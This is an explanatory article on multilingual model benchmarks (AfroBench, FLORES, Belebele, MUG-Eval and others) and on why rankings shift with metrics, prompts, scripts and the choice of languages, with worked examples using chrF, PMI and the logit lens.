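Gemma always comes first, but the order of Llama and Aya-101 depends on the method and on which other models are included. When only these three models are ranked, a zero for Aya-101 counts the same as any other last place. Among all twelve, it drops Aya-101 to joint eleventh, and Llama moves ahead in average rank even though neither model's scores have changed.

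Like Kendall's tau, average ranks ignore the size of a lead. Aya-101 leads Gemma by 12 points at answering questions in an African language about an English or French text. Gemma leads Llama by 0.6 points on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge. When only these three models are ranked, the first lead counts no more than the second.

Standardised scores keep the size of a lead, but they also depend on which models are compared, since a few very bad results widen the spread and make the other differences look smaller. When all the scores are close to guessing, as on Taxi-1500, standardising enlarges small chance differences until they count as much as real differences on other tests.

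How much each task should count depends on what the model will be used for, so no formula can settle it. Translation and summarisation supply three of AfroBench's 16 scores, which is too few for someone choosing a model to write Hausa news summaries and too many for someone who needs to sort customer messages.

### Prompts matter more for classification than for translation

For five of the models, Ojo and colleagues compared the score from the best prompt with the average score over all the prompts. On FLORES the difference was never more than 0.7 points. On SIB-200 it ranged from 3.1 points for Gemma 2 27B to 11 for Llama 3.1 70B. Hate speech detection scores varied even more, with a difference of 14 points for GPT-4o.

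This can reverse a ranking. Llama 3.1 8B and LLaMAX are about the same size:

| Model | Topics, best prompt | Topics, average prompt | Translation into African languages, best prompt | Translation into African languages, average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX | 49.8 | 23.5 | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.4 | 16.1 |

LLaMAX is the better topic classifier if users find the right prompt, but much worse if they don't. It is the better translator in both cases. Reporting the best prompt's score keeps one badly chosen instruction from lowering a model's result, as Ojo and colleagues intended. It also favours models whose scores vary widely between prompts, because they have a better chance of one very high result. Each model is tested with five prompts for topic classification but only three for translation.

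Solved examples don't reliably remove this sensitivity. Ojo and colleagues gave three models five examples per task. Gemma 2 27B's score rose from 57.3 to 62.5 on topic classification but fell from 50.8 to 14.5 on named entity recognition, where it had beaten every other model.

### Specialists for classification and for translation

AfroBench also includes models trained for a single task. For the labelling tasks, the researchers took AfroXLMR, a small model adapted to African languages, and trained it on labelled examples. For translation they used the 3.3-billion-parameter model from *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB).

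Specialist models have scores in 12 of the 16 columns and beat all twelve general models in nine of them. The margin is large where the output has a strict form. On named entities, AfroXLMR scores 84.6, while the best general model, Gemma 2 27B, scores 50.8. NLLB beats Gemini 1.5 Pro by 40.4 to 37.6 when translating into African languages and by 47.8 to 41.7 when translating out of them. NLLB can't classify topics and AfroXLMR can't translate, so an overall ranking couldn't meaningfully include either.

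The general models outscore the specialists on topic classification, cross-lingual question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On topic classification, Gemini scores 76.7 and AfroXLMR 74.4. On inference, GPT-4o scores 64.3 and AfroXLMR 61.4, but *IrokoBench* reports a higher score, 65.7, for a version of AfroXLMR that covers more languages and learned the task only from English examples. The two papers' inference scores are probably comparable, since both report 51.5 for Aya-101 and 42.8 for Gemma 2 27B.

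The advantage of translation specialists may also have more to do with training text than with specialisation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, continued the pre-training of several open models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. They replaced AfroBench's character-based score with SSA-COMET, a learned metric for African languages, because it agrees better with human judges. These are their results for translation:

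| Model | Before | After single-language text | After their preferred mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.5 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 62.4 | | |
| NLLB 54B | 65.7 | | |

The preferred mixture adds computer code, maths and machine-translated documents to the single-language text. Neither mixture contains translated sentence pairs, yet after this training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma slightly outscores NLLB 3.3B, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma matches the much larger NLLB.

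The gains on other tasks were smaller, and some scores fell. After training on single-language text, the larger Gemma rose by 13.3 points in translation and 5.4 in inference but lost 1.5 on MMLU. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on so much ordinary web text weakened some of its reasoning ability. With the preferred mixture, its MMLU score was 48.5, just above its original score.

### Newer models on AfroBench-Lite

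Ojo and colleagues later ran AfroBench-Lite on newer models, and the October 2026 *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* still relies on those results. The averages for African languages include:

| Model | Topics | Translation into African languages | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.9 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.2 | 33.1 | 52.6 |
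| Llama 4 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.6 | 39.1 | 43.5 |

From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the topic classification score rose by 7.6 points and the translation score fell by 6.0 chrF points. A team that upgraded because of the higher average or topic score could have ended up with worse translations, though the drop in chrF may partly reflect freer wording.

Llama 4 beats Gemma 3 on both topics and translation but has a lower average, for much the same reason as Aya-101. It scores 24.6 on reading comprehension and 15.8 on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would get 25. Its English scores on these tests are just as bad, at 25.0 and 11.2. But it solves 97.6% of the English maths problems, and a model that can do that should beat guessing on school questions in English, so the problem is probably the prompt or how the scoring program read the answers. On the other five tasks, Llama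 4 averages 61.6 and Gemma 3 averages 52.2.

First place is doubtful for a similar reason. GPT-4.1 leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by half a point on average, helped by an eight-point lead in reading comprehension. But in English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scores 73.9 and Gemini 63.0, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scores 93.7. It is hard to believe that the two stronger models understand English passages so much worse than Gemma does. Without reading comprehension, Gemini would lead by 68.1 to 67.4.

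## Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 in 44 languages

AfroBench tests translation mainly between African languages and English or French. In August 2026, Adnan Al Ali and three colleagues published *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, which tests translation in every direction among 44 languages and so shows how much a score depends on the language the model translates into.

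The study covers Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Mistral's Ministral 3 (14 billion). Each has a base version and an instruction-tuned version. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) evaluates Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, the successors to Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

Al Ali and colleagues scored SIB-200 by macro-F1, Belebele by accuracy and FLORES-200 translation by chrF (strictly chrF++, given their settings). The 44 languages make 1,892 translation directions with 1,011 sentences each, so every model produced about 1.9 million translations.

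Only the topic test had an instruction, which was in English. The prompts for the other two contained a few solved examples, and the models had to continue the pattern. Al Ali and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a model links each language to English, and an English instruction could have biased that measurement. Translating the instruction into 44 languages was not feasible.

### The order of the models

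Gemma translates best into all 44 languages, in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. Second place depends on the version. Averaged over the target languages, the base models score 44.1 (Gemma), 38.4 (Ministral) and 36.7 (Qwen), and the instruction-tuned models score 43.6 (Gemma), 35.7 (Qwen) and 21.6 (Ministral).

The published results don't establish whether this order holds on all three tests, because Al Ali and colleagues give exact translation scores but show the SIB-200 and Belebele scores only as plots of their spread across languages. Several models average above 80% on Belebele. On SIB-200, Qwen's lowest scores in any language are 63.4 (base) and 63.9 (instruction-tuned), while Ministral scores 19.9 and 21.7 in Amharic. Gemma has no outlier that low. Ministral therefore has the lowest worst-language score on SIB-200, although its base version ranks second in average translation.

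Another multiple-choice test reverses the translation order completely. In its report *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral ran the same three base models on a multilingual version of MMLU, the test of school and university knowledge:

| Base model | Multilingual MMLU | chrF into eight languages | chrF into all 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.4 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.2 | 39.8 | 38.4 |
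| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

The eight languages are those for which Mistral breaks down its own models' MMLU scores: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. MMLU ranks the models in exactly the opposite order to either translation column (Kendall's tau is −1). Mistral is unlikely to have biased the comparison in favour of its own model, since Qwen comes out ahead. But MMLU scores depend on knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law as much as on knowledge of a language, so the reversal doesn't show that Qwen reads these languages better than Gemma.

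### A Chinese character and a Latin letter

The translation scores differ far more between target languages than between models:

| Into | Qwen3 base | Gemma 3 base | Ministral 3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.4 | 62.4 | 59.4 |
| Italian | 46.0 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
| Arabic | 39.1 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| Chinese | 19.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Amharic | 7.9 | 24.5 | 4.6 |

All three models score less than half as high on chrF in Chinese as in Italian. The real difference in quality is probably smaller, because the writing system explains much of the gap. A Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable with its own meaning, so a sentence needs far fewer characters than in Italian, and each wrong one changes a larger share of the character sequences that chrF compares.

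"The team won the match" is 球队赢了比赛 in Chinese. If a model writes "final" instead of "match" in both languages, one Chinese character changes, giving 球队赢了决赛.

| Length of sequence | English matches | Chinese matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14/18 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/17 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 11/16 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 10/15 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 9/14 | 0/2 |
| 6 | 8/13 | 0/1 |
| chrF | 68.3 | 37.8 |

The mistake is the same, but the Chinese score is little more than half the English one. Al Ali and colleagues also counted words, which widens the gap to 70.6 for English and 32.4 for Chinese, because the unspaced Chinese sentence counts as a single wrong word.

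So translations that score 20 in Chinese may be as good as those that score 46 in Italian. Nobody can give the exact Italian equivalent of a Chinese score, because it depends on the kinds of error and on how freely translators choose their wording in each language.

Other scripts have smaller effects. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) points out that chrF has fewer characters to match in scripts that leave out most vowels, like Arabic, or attach them to the consonants, like Hindi. The paper says chrF should behave much like BLEU for Chinese and Japanese.

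Each Amharic character also represents a consonant and a vowel, which probably lowers every model's scores in the language. The script can't explain why Gemma scores 24.5 and Ministral 4.6, because both models wrote in it and were compared with the same references. Ministral's very low topic score in Amharic also suggests that it has little ability in the language.

### Averaging over target languages

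As with XGLM and BLOOM, the average score depends heavily on the choice of languages. The base version of Gemma averages 51.0 when translating into French, Italian and Spanish, and 25.8 into Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Testing every model on the same languages removes this problem but leaves another. A point of chrF is harder to gain in some languages than in others, and a plain average counts all points equally. The base versions of Qwen and Ministral show how this can decide a ranking:

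| | Indonesian | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 52.8 | 23.8 | 38.3 |
| Ministral 3 | 50.1 | 25.2 | 37.7 |

Qwen leads by 2.7 points in Indonesian and Ministral by 1.4 in Japanese, so Qwen has the higher average. But Ministral's lead is larger as a percentage of the scores (5.9% against 5.4%). If a point in Japanese is worth twice as much as a point in Indonesian, Ministral should rank first.

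Al Ali and colleagues repeated the translation test on BOUQuET, a dataset with text from other domains. Ministral's base version beats Qwen's in 31 of the 44 target languages, but Qwen has the higher average, 39.9 to 39.8. Qwen's lead in Khmer, 31.9 to 14.6, outweighs Ministral's small leads in a dozen other languages.

Comparing models within one target language avoids both problems, because the script, the references and the value of a point are the same for every model. It is also more useful for choosing a model. On both datasets, Qwen beats Ministral in all six Southeast Asian languages (Indonesian, Javanese, Khmer, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese), and Ministral beats Qwen in most of the others. Gemma leads in every language, so it ranks first however the languages are weighted.

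### Ministral's missing translations

Ministral's instruction-tuned version scores 45.6 when translating into English, compared with 59.4 for the base version, and the drop is much larger for most other target languages. Al Ali and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned version often failed to follow the few-shot template and provide a translation.

The instruction-tuned models received the examples as a conversation. The user writes a sentence in one language, and the assistant answers with the same sentence in another. After five of these exchanges, the user writes the sentence to be translated. No message contains an instruction to translate. A base model continues the pattern, but an instruction-tuned model may reply to the last sentence instead of translating it.

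Mistral's training may have encouraged this. According to *Ministral 3*, the company first trained the model to imitate a larger one, Mistral Medium 3, on instructions and answers. It then had the model write two responses to each prompt and trained it towards the one a reward model scored higher. Such training should make a model better at answering people, but it includes little training in continuing an unexplained pattern.

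The pattern of losses doesn't look like a loss of language ability:

| Into | Ministral 3 base | Ministral 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Italian | 47.1 | 18.7 |
| Bulgarian | 46.8 | 15.1 |
| Georgian | 35.7 | 26.5 |
| Khmer | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Amharic | 4.6 | 6.5 |

It would be strange if a European company's tuning left a model worse at writing Italian than Georgian while improving its Amharic and Khmer. Ministral's BOUQuET score for translation into English also fell from 59.2 to 25.3, and it is implausible that the model lost the ability to write English through tuning.

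Assuming that failed answers scored zero and the rest were as good as the base model's, about a quarter of the answers into English and 60% of those into Italian failed. The real shares are probably higher, because even a reply in the wrong words shares some characters with the reference and so scores above zero.

The models got more help with the form of the answer on the two classification tests than in translation. On SIB-200, the instruction-tuned models' answers already began with "The topic is:", so the models only had to add a label. On Belebele, Al Ali and colleagues blocked the asterisk, which these models often use for formatting. In translation, they limited the length but did nothing comparable to start the answer. The procedure suited their study of models' internal workings, but it makes Ministral's translation score a poor guide for anyone who would simply ask for a translation.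 Rerunning the test with one added sentence of instruction would show how much of the loss remains.

Instruction tuning seems to slightly lower other models' scores on this kind of prompt too. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B five examples and had it translate African languages, the base version scored 52.5 on SSA-COMET and the instruction-tuned version scored 47.8.

Aya-101's zeros on AfroBench were probably format failures too, and *Multi-SFT* (2026) contains what looks like another case, this time on multiple-choice tests. The paper compares the official instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B with a version tuned on its own multilingual data:

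| Version of Qwen3 14B | FLORES | Belebele | English MMLU | English XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 60.8 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 67.0 |
| Multi-SFT | 51.8 | 91.7 | 77.4 | 59.8 |

The official model scores clearly higher than the other version on translation, but below the 25% expected from guessing on both multiple-choice tests. It also beats the other version on XQuAD, in which a model writes out the answer to a question about a passage, so it can read English. As with Llama 4 on AfroBench-Lite, the low multiple-choice scores probably come from the prompt or how the scoring program read the answers, rather than from an inability to understand the text.

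### Scoring a translation by how much the source helps

Because chrF isn't comparable across target languages, Al Ali and colleagues devised another score for their analysis. It is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. Here the two things are a source sentence x and the model's own translation y:

PMI(x, y) = log (p(y | x) / p(y))

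The model itself computes both probabilities. The prompt for p(y | x) contains five translated examples and the source sentence, while the prompt for p(y) contains only the target-language side of the same examples. A good translation should be likely given the first prompt and much less likely given the second. A fluent sentence unrelated to the source would be about equally likely given either prompt, so its PMI would be near zero.

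Suppose the translation has three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the source | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.432 |
| Without the source | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |

The source makes the translation 720 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 720 is 6.58. Dividing this by the number of tokens gives 2.19 and keeps long sentences from automatically scoring higher.

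If a model predicts all Amharic text poorly, both probabilities are lower and the effect largely cancels out. Dividing by the number of tokens reintroduces some of it. If the tokeniser split the same translation into six pieces instead of three, the source would still make it 720 times as likely, but the score would fall to 1.10. Al Ali and colleagues claim only that PMI depends less on the target language than chrF does. In their plots, Chinese is far from the other languages on chrF, while the outliers on PMI are milder and differ from model to model.

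The new score was checked by correlating it with chrF across source languages, separately for each target language, and averaging the results. For the base versions of Gemma and Ministral, the average correlation was 0.96 on both FLORES and BOUQuET. For the instruction-tuned models, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.83, except for Gemma on FLORES, where it was 0.26.

They suspect contamination. A model that has memorised the FLORES translations assigns them a high probability even without the source, so PMI falls while chrF stays high. The same model's correlation of 0.79 on BOUQuET fits this explanation, as does the fact that tuning lowered Gemma's chrF by only 0.5 points on FLORES but 3.8 on BOUQuET. However, Qwen shows the same pattern, with losses of 0.9 and 5.1 points, and its PMI correlates reasonably well with chrF on FLORES (0.78). The explanation also requires Gemma to have memorised the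 sentences during instruction tuning, because its base version doesn't have this problem.

PMI can't rank different models. Each model scores its own translations, so one that confidently mistranslates a word gets a higher score. The models also split text into tokens differently, and the score has no upper limit. A PMI of 2.2 for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma wouldn't show which model translates better.

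### Alignment with English

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether a model's internal links between languages predict its scores. A model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers. To measure alignment, researchers can take the numbers for a Swahili sentence and check whether the most similar English sentence in the collection is its translation. The share of correct matches is Swahili's alignment with English. Al Ali and colleagues tried 27 variants of such measures. These are the highest correlations with each test across the 44 languages:

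| | Topics (F1) | Reading (accuracy) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 base | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 3 base | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Ministral 3 instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Within a single model, alignment with English predicts both kinds of test fairly well. The correlations are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many attempts, and Ministral's extreme result in Amharic may account for much of its near-perfect correlation on topic classification. The correlations are also of little use for ranking the models. Gemma has some of the lowest correlations but the best translations, perhaps because it handles the 44 languages more evenly, which leaves less variation to predict.

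Earlier work had found the same link for classification. *MEXA* (2024) estimates how well a model covers a language by multiplying the model's English score on Belebele by that language's alignment with English, and it covers 203 language labels in FLORES. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat, 2025) had already examined both understanding and translation, although Al Ali and colleagues present translation as unexplored for this type of model. Its 2026 version adds evidence of cause and effect. When a model answered a question wrongly in another language, replacing its internal numbers in the middle layers with those for the English version of the question could correct the answer.

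Al Ali and colleagues also tested whether direct alignment between the source and target languages matters for translation. They predicted PMI from a weighted mixture of three alignments: source with English, English with target, and source with target. In each model's best mixture, the source-target alignment got at most 12% of the weight, which they take as a sign that models translate through English internally. If so, translation depends on two alignments and topic classification on only one, so a model with weak alignment between English and the target language could still do well on topic classification.

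The result was very different for seven pairs of closely related languages, such as Czech and Slovak or Hindi and Urdu. The direct link got at least 84% of the weight for these pairs, but that estimate is uncertain because it was fitted to only 14 translation directions.

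## When a model knows the answer but cannot write it in the language

If models translate through English internally, as Al Ali and colleagues think, a model could find the right word in English and still fail to put it into Marathi. Two models could then score the same on topic classification in Marathi but differ widely when translating from English into Marathi. This might also help explain why the ranking of three models on AfroBench changed with the direction of translation.

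In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a large share of failures in multilingual generation happen at this last step. They tested this on a minimal generation task, translating single words. Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, translated 400 ordinary words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

### Reading an answer before it is finished

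Both models process text in 32 layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and normally only the last list is turned into a word. The model rescales that list and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

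The logit lens, a tool that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these last steps to the numbers from an earlier layer:

p_i = softmax(W × norm(h_i))

Here h_i is the list of numbers after layer i, norm is the rescaling, and W is the matrix. The most probable token in p_i is the one the model would write if it stopped after layer i.

In one of the published examples, a model has to translate the Spanish word *lento* ("slow") into Uzbek, where the right answer is *sekin*. In the third-last layer, the lens shows *chậm*, the Vietnamese word for "slow". Some invented scores show how the model could still arrive at the right answer:

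| | chậm | slow | sekin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the third-last layer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Score in the last layer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

If the last layer produced a wrong Uzbek word instead, Bafna and colleagues would call it a translation failure, because the model had found the concept and couldn't express it in Uzbek. If no earlier layer had produced a word for "slow" in any language other than Spanish, they would conclude that the model never solved the task. Their main measure is the share of failures that happen in translation:

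share = (words right in some earlier layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

Suppose the concept appears in an earlier layer for 300 of the 400 words, but only 100 final answers are right. Then the share is 200/300, or 67%.

### How often the concept was there and the word was wrong

These are the average shares over all 36 target languages:

| Translating from | Aya-23 | Llama 3.1 |
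|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Bafna and colleagues report results for each language but no average for each resource level. The share is relatively low for well-supported target languages such as German, Italian and Portuguese, and higher for low-resource ones. It reaches 82.3% for Aya-23 from Spanish into Catalan and 91.1% for Llama 3.1 from Spanish into Marathi. From Spanish or Hindi, the models usually find the concept even when the target is a language like Nepali, but they rarely write the right word.

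The pattern is different when the model is weak in the source language. Aya-23 doesn't officially support Telugu, and for 74% of the words it had to translate from Telugu into Cebuano, the concept never appeared. Difficulty writing Cebuano can therefore explain at most about a quarter of those failures.

In a smaller test on four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 found about as many concepts as the 8-billion version but wrote more of the words correctly. The two models could therefore score equally on a test of understanding while the larger one scored clearly higher on a test of writing.

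Models make the same kind of mistake when they answer questions about facts. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes a model that had the English word "Ottawa" in its middle layers but then wrote "Toronto" in Chinese. In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model internally ranked "London" high but the Spanish form, "Londres", low. Further training for consistency between languages lifted the Spanish form above the English one, so the model already had the knowledge. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found both such errors and cases in which the model never formed a correct answer in English.

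### What the logit lens cannot show

Part of the barrier may come from the scoring. Bafna and colleagues accepted only exact matches with a list of translations from Google Translate, and these lists were much shorter for some languages than for others:

| Target language | Accepted words per concept |
|---|---|
| German | 9.8 |
| Portuguese | 8.6 |
| Marathi | 2.3 |
| Catalan | 1.4 |
| Nepali | 1.1 |
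| Amharic | 1 |

A model that writes a good synonym in Nepali will usually get no credit, while a correct word in any of 35 languages counts in the earlier layers. A synonym missing from the list of accepted answers therefore looks like a translation failure, and the two languages with the highest shares of translation failures have short lists.

A layer can also be counted as having found the concept when it has only copied the source word. *Lento* means "slow" in Italian and Portuguese as well as Spanish, so repeating the Spanish word would count. Copying can't explain the whole result, because no other language in the study uses the Telugu script, and more than half of Llama's failures when translating from Telugu still count as translation failures.

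The logit lens itself may favour English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same internal numbers to test which language they resembled. The plain logit lens gave English much more weight than either a tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer, or a method that compared the numbers with those typical of each language.

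This casts doubt on how much of the models' internal work happens in English. Bafna and colleagues found that English made up 48.5% of the correct words in Llama's earlier layers and 30.7% in Aya-23's. This problem matters less for their main result, since they accepted words for a concept in almost any language. But a layer may hold a concept in a form the lens can't read, and a word the lens finds may play no part in producing the final answer.

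Whole sentences are much harder to study in this way. One model was translating a French sentence into Chinese. The sentence said that somebody's three minutes had not started yet. At layer 27, the lens showed "my three minutes", then a repeated syllable and the Chinese for "start", then "right" and a Chinese question particle. Checking this mixture against a list of accepted answers would not show whether the model had understood the sentence correctly.

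The lens also doesn't show whether the model had worked out the whole sentence before it began to write, because it reads each token of the translation after the model has written the previous ones. Bafna and colleagues claim to have confirmed the hypothesis only for single words, and warn that it may be difficult to test on other tasks.

Results for words resemble results for sentences. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tested six models on translating words to and from English in more than 2,700 languages. In the languages that FLORES+ covers, the word scores correlated with sentence-level BLEU at 0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it. The models also understood more words than they could produce, but the scoring exaggerates this difference because synonyms from a dictionary counted as correct in English, and there was no such dictionary for the other languages.

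### When understanding is the bottleneck

On maths problems, the difficulty is almost entirely in understanding the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested models that write out their reasoning, mostly in English, before they answer. On an easy set of problems, Qwen3-4B got 96.5% right in English and 29.3% in Swahili.

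The researchers then helped the model in two ways. They began its reasoning with a correct English translation of the problem, which removes failures to understand it. They also took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, which removes failures to write it up in Swahili:

| Help given | Accuracy in Swahili |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Answer taken from the reasoning | 31.7% |
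| English translation | 88.0% |
| Both | 90.1% |

Kang and colleagues split the 67.2-point gap between Swahili and English into parts by averaging each kind of help's effect over the order in which the two were added, as SHAP values do. The translation adds 58.7 points on its own and 58.4 when the model already has the other help. The average, 58.6 points, is 87% of the gap. The same calculation attributes 3% to writing and leaves 10% for reasoning.

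This is consistent with the translation barrier hypothesis, because the answer to a maths problem is usually a number or a formula. A model that writes poor Swahili can still write "42". In this respect, the test is like topic classification, where the model picks from a given set of labels.

### Languages that models claim, write and use

Saying that a model "supports 100 languages" can mean several things. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) distinguishes between the languages a model is claimed to support, those in which it can produce recognisable text, and those in which it can reliably complete tasks.

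To find out what five leading models claimed, they asked each for a list of its languages in 20 different wordings. They then had the model write a sentence in every language it had listed, and checked the sentence with GlotLID, a program that identifies languages:

| Model | Listed at least once | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
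| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The models' claims are a poor guide to what they can do. Gemini listed the fewest languages, yet it was the best at staying in the requested language when writing long texts in the languages with the least data. These are some of the results on actual tasks, with translation scored by chrF++:

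| Model | Into English | Out of English | Working code | Right language, fewest resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 35.4 | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3 | 27.6 | 65.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 31.1 | 25.0 | 59.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.3 | 31.0 | 64.5% | 89.3% |

GPT-5.4 comes first in translation, Claude in code and Gemini in keeping to the target language. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that there is "no single multilingual ordering". The coding task mainly tests understanding, since the model reads a description in one of 203 languages and writes a Python program. The target-language test measures writing only in a very limited sense, because a text full of mistakes passes as long as GlotLID recognises the language. GlotLID recognised only 90.0% of genuine samples from the languages in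 that group, so Gemini could hardly have scored higher.

The scores for translation into English look too low. Gemini and Llama score worse into English than out of it, although English is usually the easier language to write. In the same study, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.8 into English, almost twice its successor's score. One likely cause is that the newer models add comments. When asked to translate a sentence from Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, Claude named the language and introduced its translation before giving it. Such remarks lower the chrF++ score even if the translation is perfect.

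The same example shows why reading and writing need separate tests. Claude answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, and Mukherjee and colleagues count its correct translation into English as a contradiction. Yet a model that can read Acehnese but not write it would be right to answer "No". They make a similar distinction when discussing Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is good at Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese but still write the language badly.

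### Scoring generation by whether it works

All these comparisons leave the metric as a possible cause of low writing scores, because a reference or word list can penalise a good answer. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, avoid references altogether. They make two copies of the same model communicate in a language and check whether the pair completes a task:

- In Easy Twenty Questions, one copy knows a secret word. The other asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the language and then picks the word from a list of 100.
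- In MCQ Conversation, which uses Belebele, one copy has the passage and the other has the question with its four answers. The second copy asks yes-or-no questions about the passage until it can choose.
- In Code Reconstruction, one copy describes a short Python function in the language. The other tries to rebuild the function from the description, and automatic tests check whether the result works.

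The replies to yes-or-no questions are in English, so only the questions and descriptions test writing in the target language. GlotLID checks that these are in the right language. The scoring ignores style, so a clumsy sentence that serves its purpose scores as well as an elegant one.

Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages. Scores on the three tasks correlate at 0.79 to 0.89 with Belebele, 0.85 to 0.90 with a multilingual version of MMLU, and 0.76 to 0.86 with MultiQ, a set of open questions graded by another model. The researchers didn't compare the tasks with a translation benchmark. Each data point is one model in one language, so the correlations are high partly because every test is easier in English than in Yoruba. Even with correlations this high, the order of the models can differ in many places from one test to another.

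Within MUG-Eval, the order of the models is fairly stable across the three tasks. Kendall's tau between their average scores is 0.57 for Easy Twenty Questions and Code Reconstruction, and 0.79 for each of the other two pairs of tasks. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the top three on every task, in varying order. The ranking depends more on the choice of languages. On MCQ Conversation, Qwen2.5 72B is second of the eight models in high-resource languages, with 76.6%, but sixth in low-resource ones, with 36.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is sixth in high-resource languages and third in low-resource ones.

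Even when a benchmark scores models by whether they complete a task, a model can fail because of the form of its answer. In Korean, Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on Easy Twenty Questions but 71.7% on MCQ Conversation, so it can evidently ask questions in the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 84.1% of the Code Reconstruction tasks in Igbo but only 51.2% in French, which it surely writes better. A description fails automatically if it copies more than 20 characters in a row from the code, and Gemini may have broken this rule more often in French.

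### What remains of the gap

Code Reconstruction gives the clearest view of what is left once no reference is involved, because the English scores show how well each model handles the programming:

| Model | English | Ten low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 49.3% |

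The five models score within about six points of one another in English but up to 32 points apart in the low-resource languages. Unusual but correct wording can't explain the wider gap, because descriptions aren't penalized for differing from a reference. Any description that leads to a working function gets full marks.

Writing may not account for all of the failures, because the copy that rebuilds the function has to read the description and may read Yoruba badly. Song and colleagues examined 80 failed GPT-4o conversations, all in English or Korean. The questioner caused most of the failures in Easy Twenty Questions. In MCQ Conversation, the copy that had to understand the passage caused most of them, so the task may measure reading more than writing.

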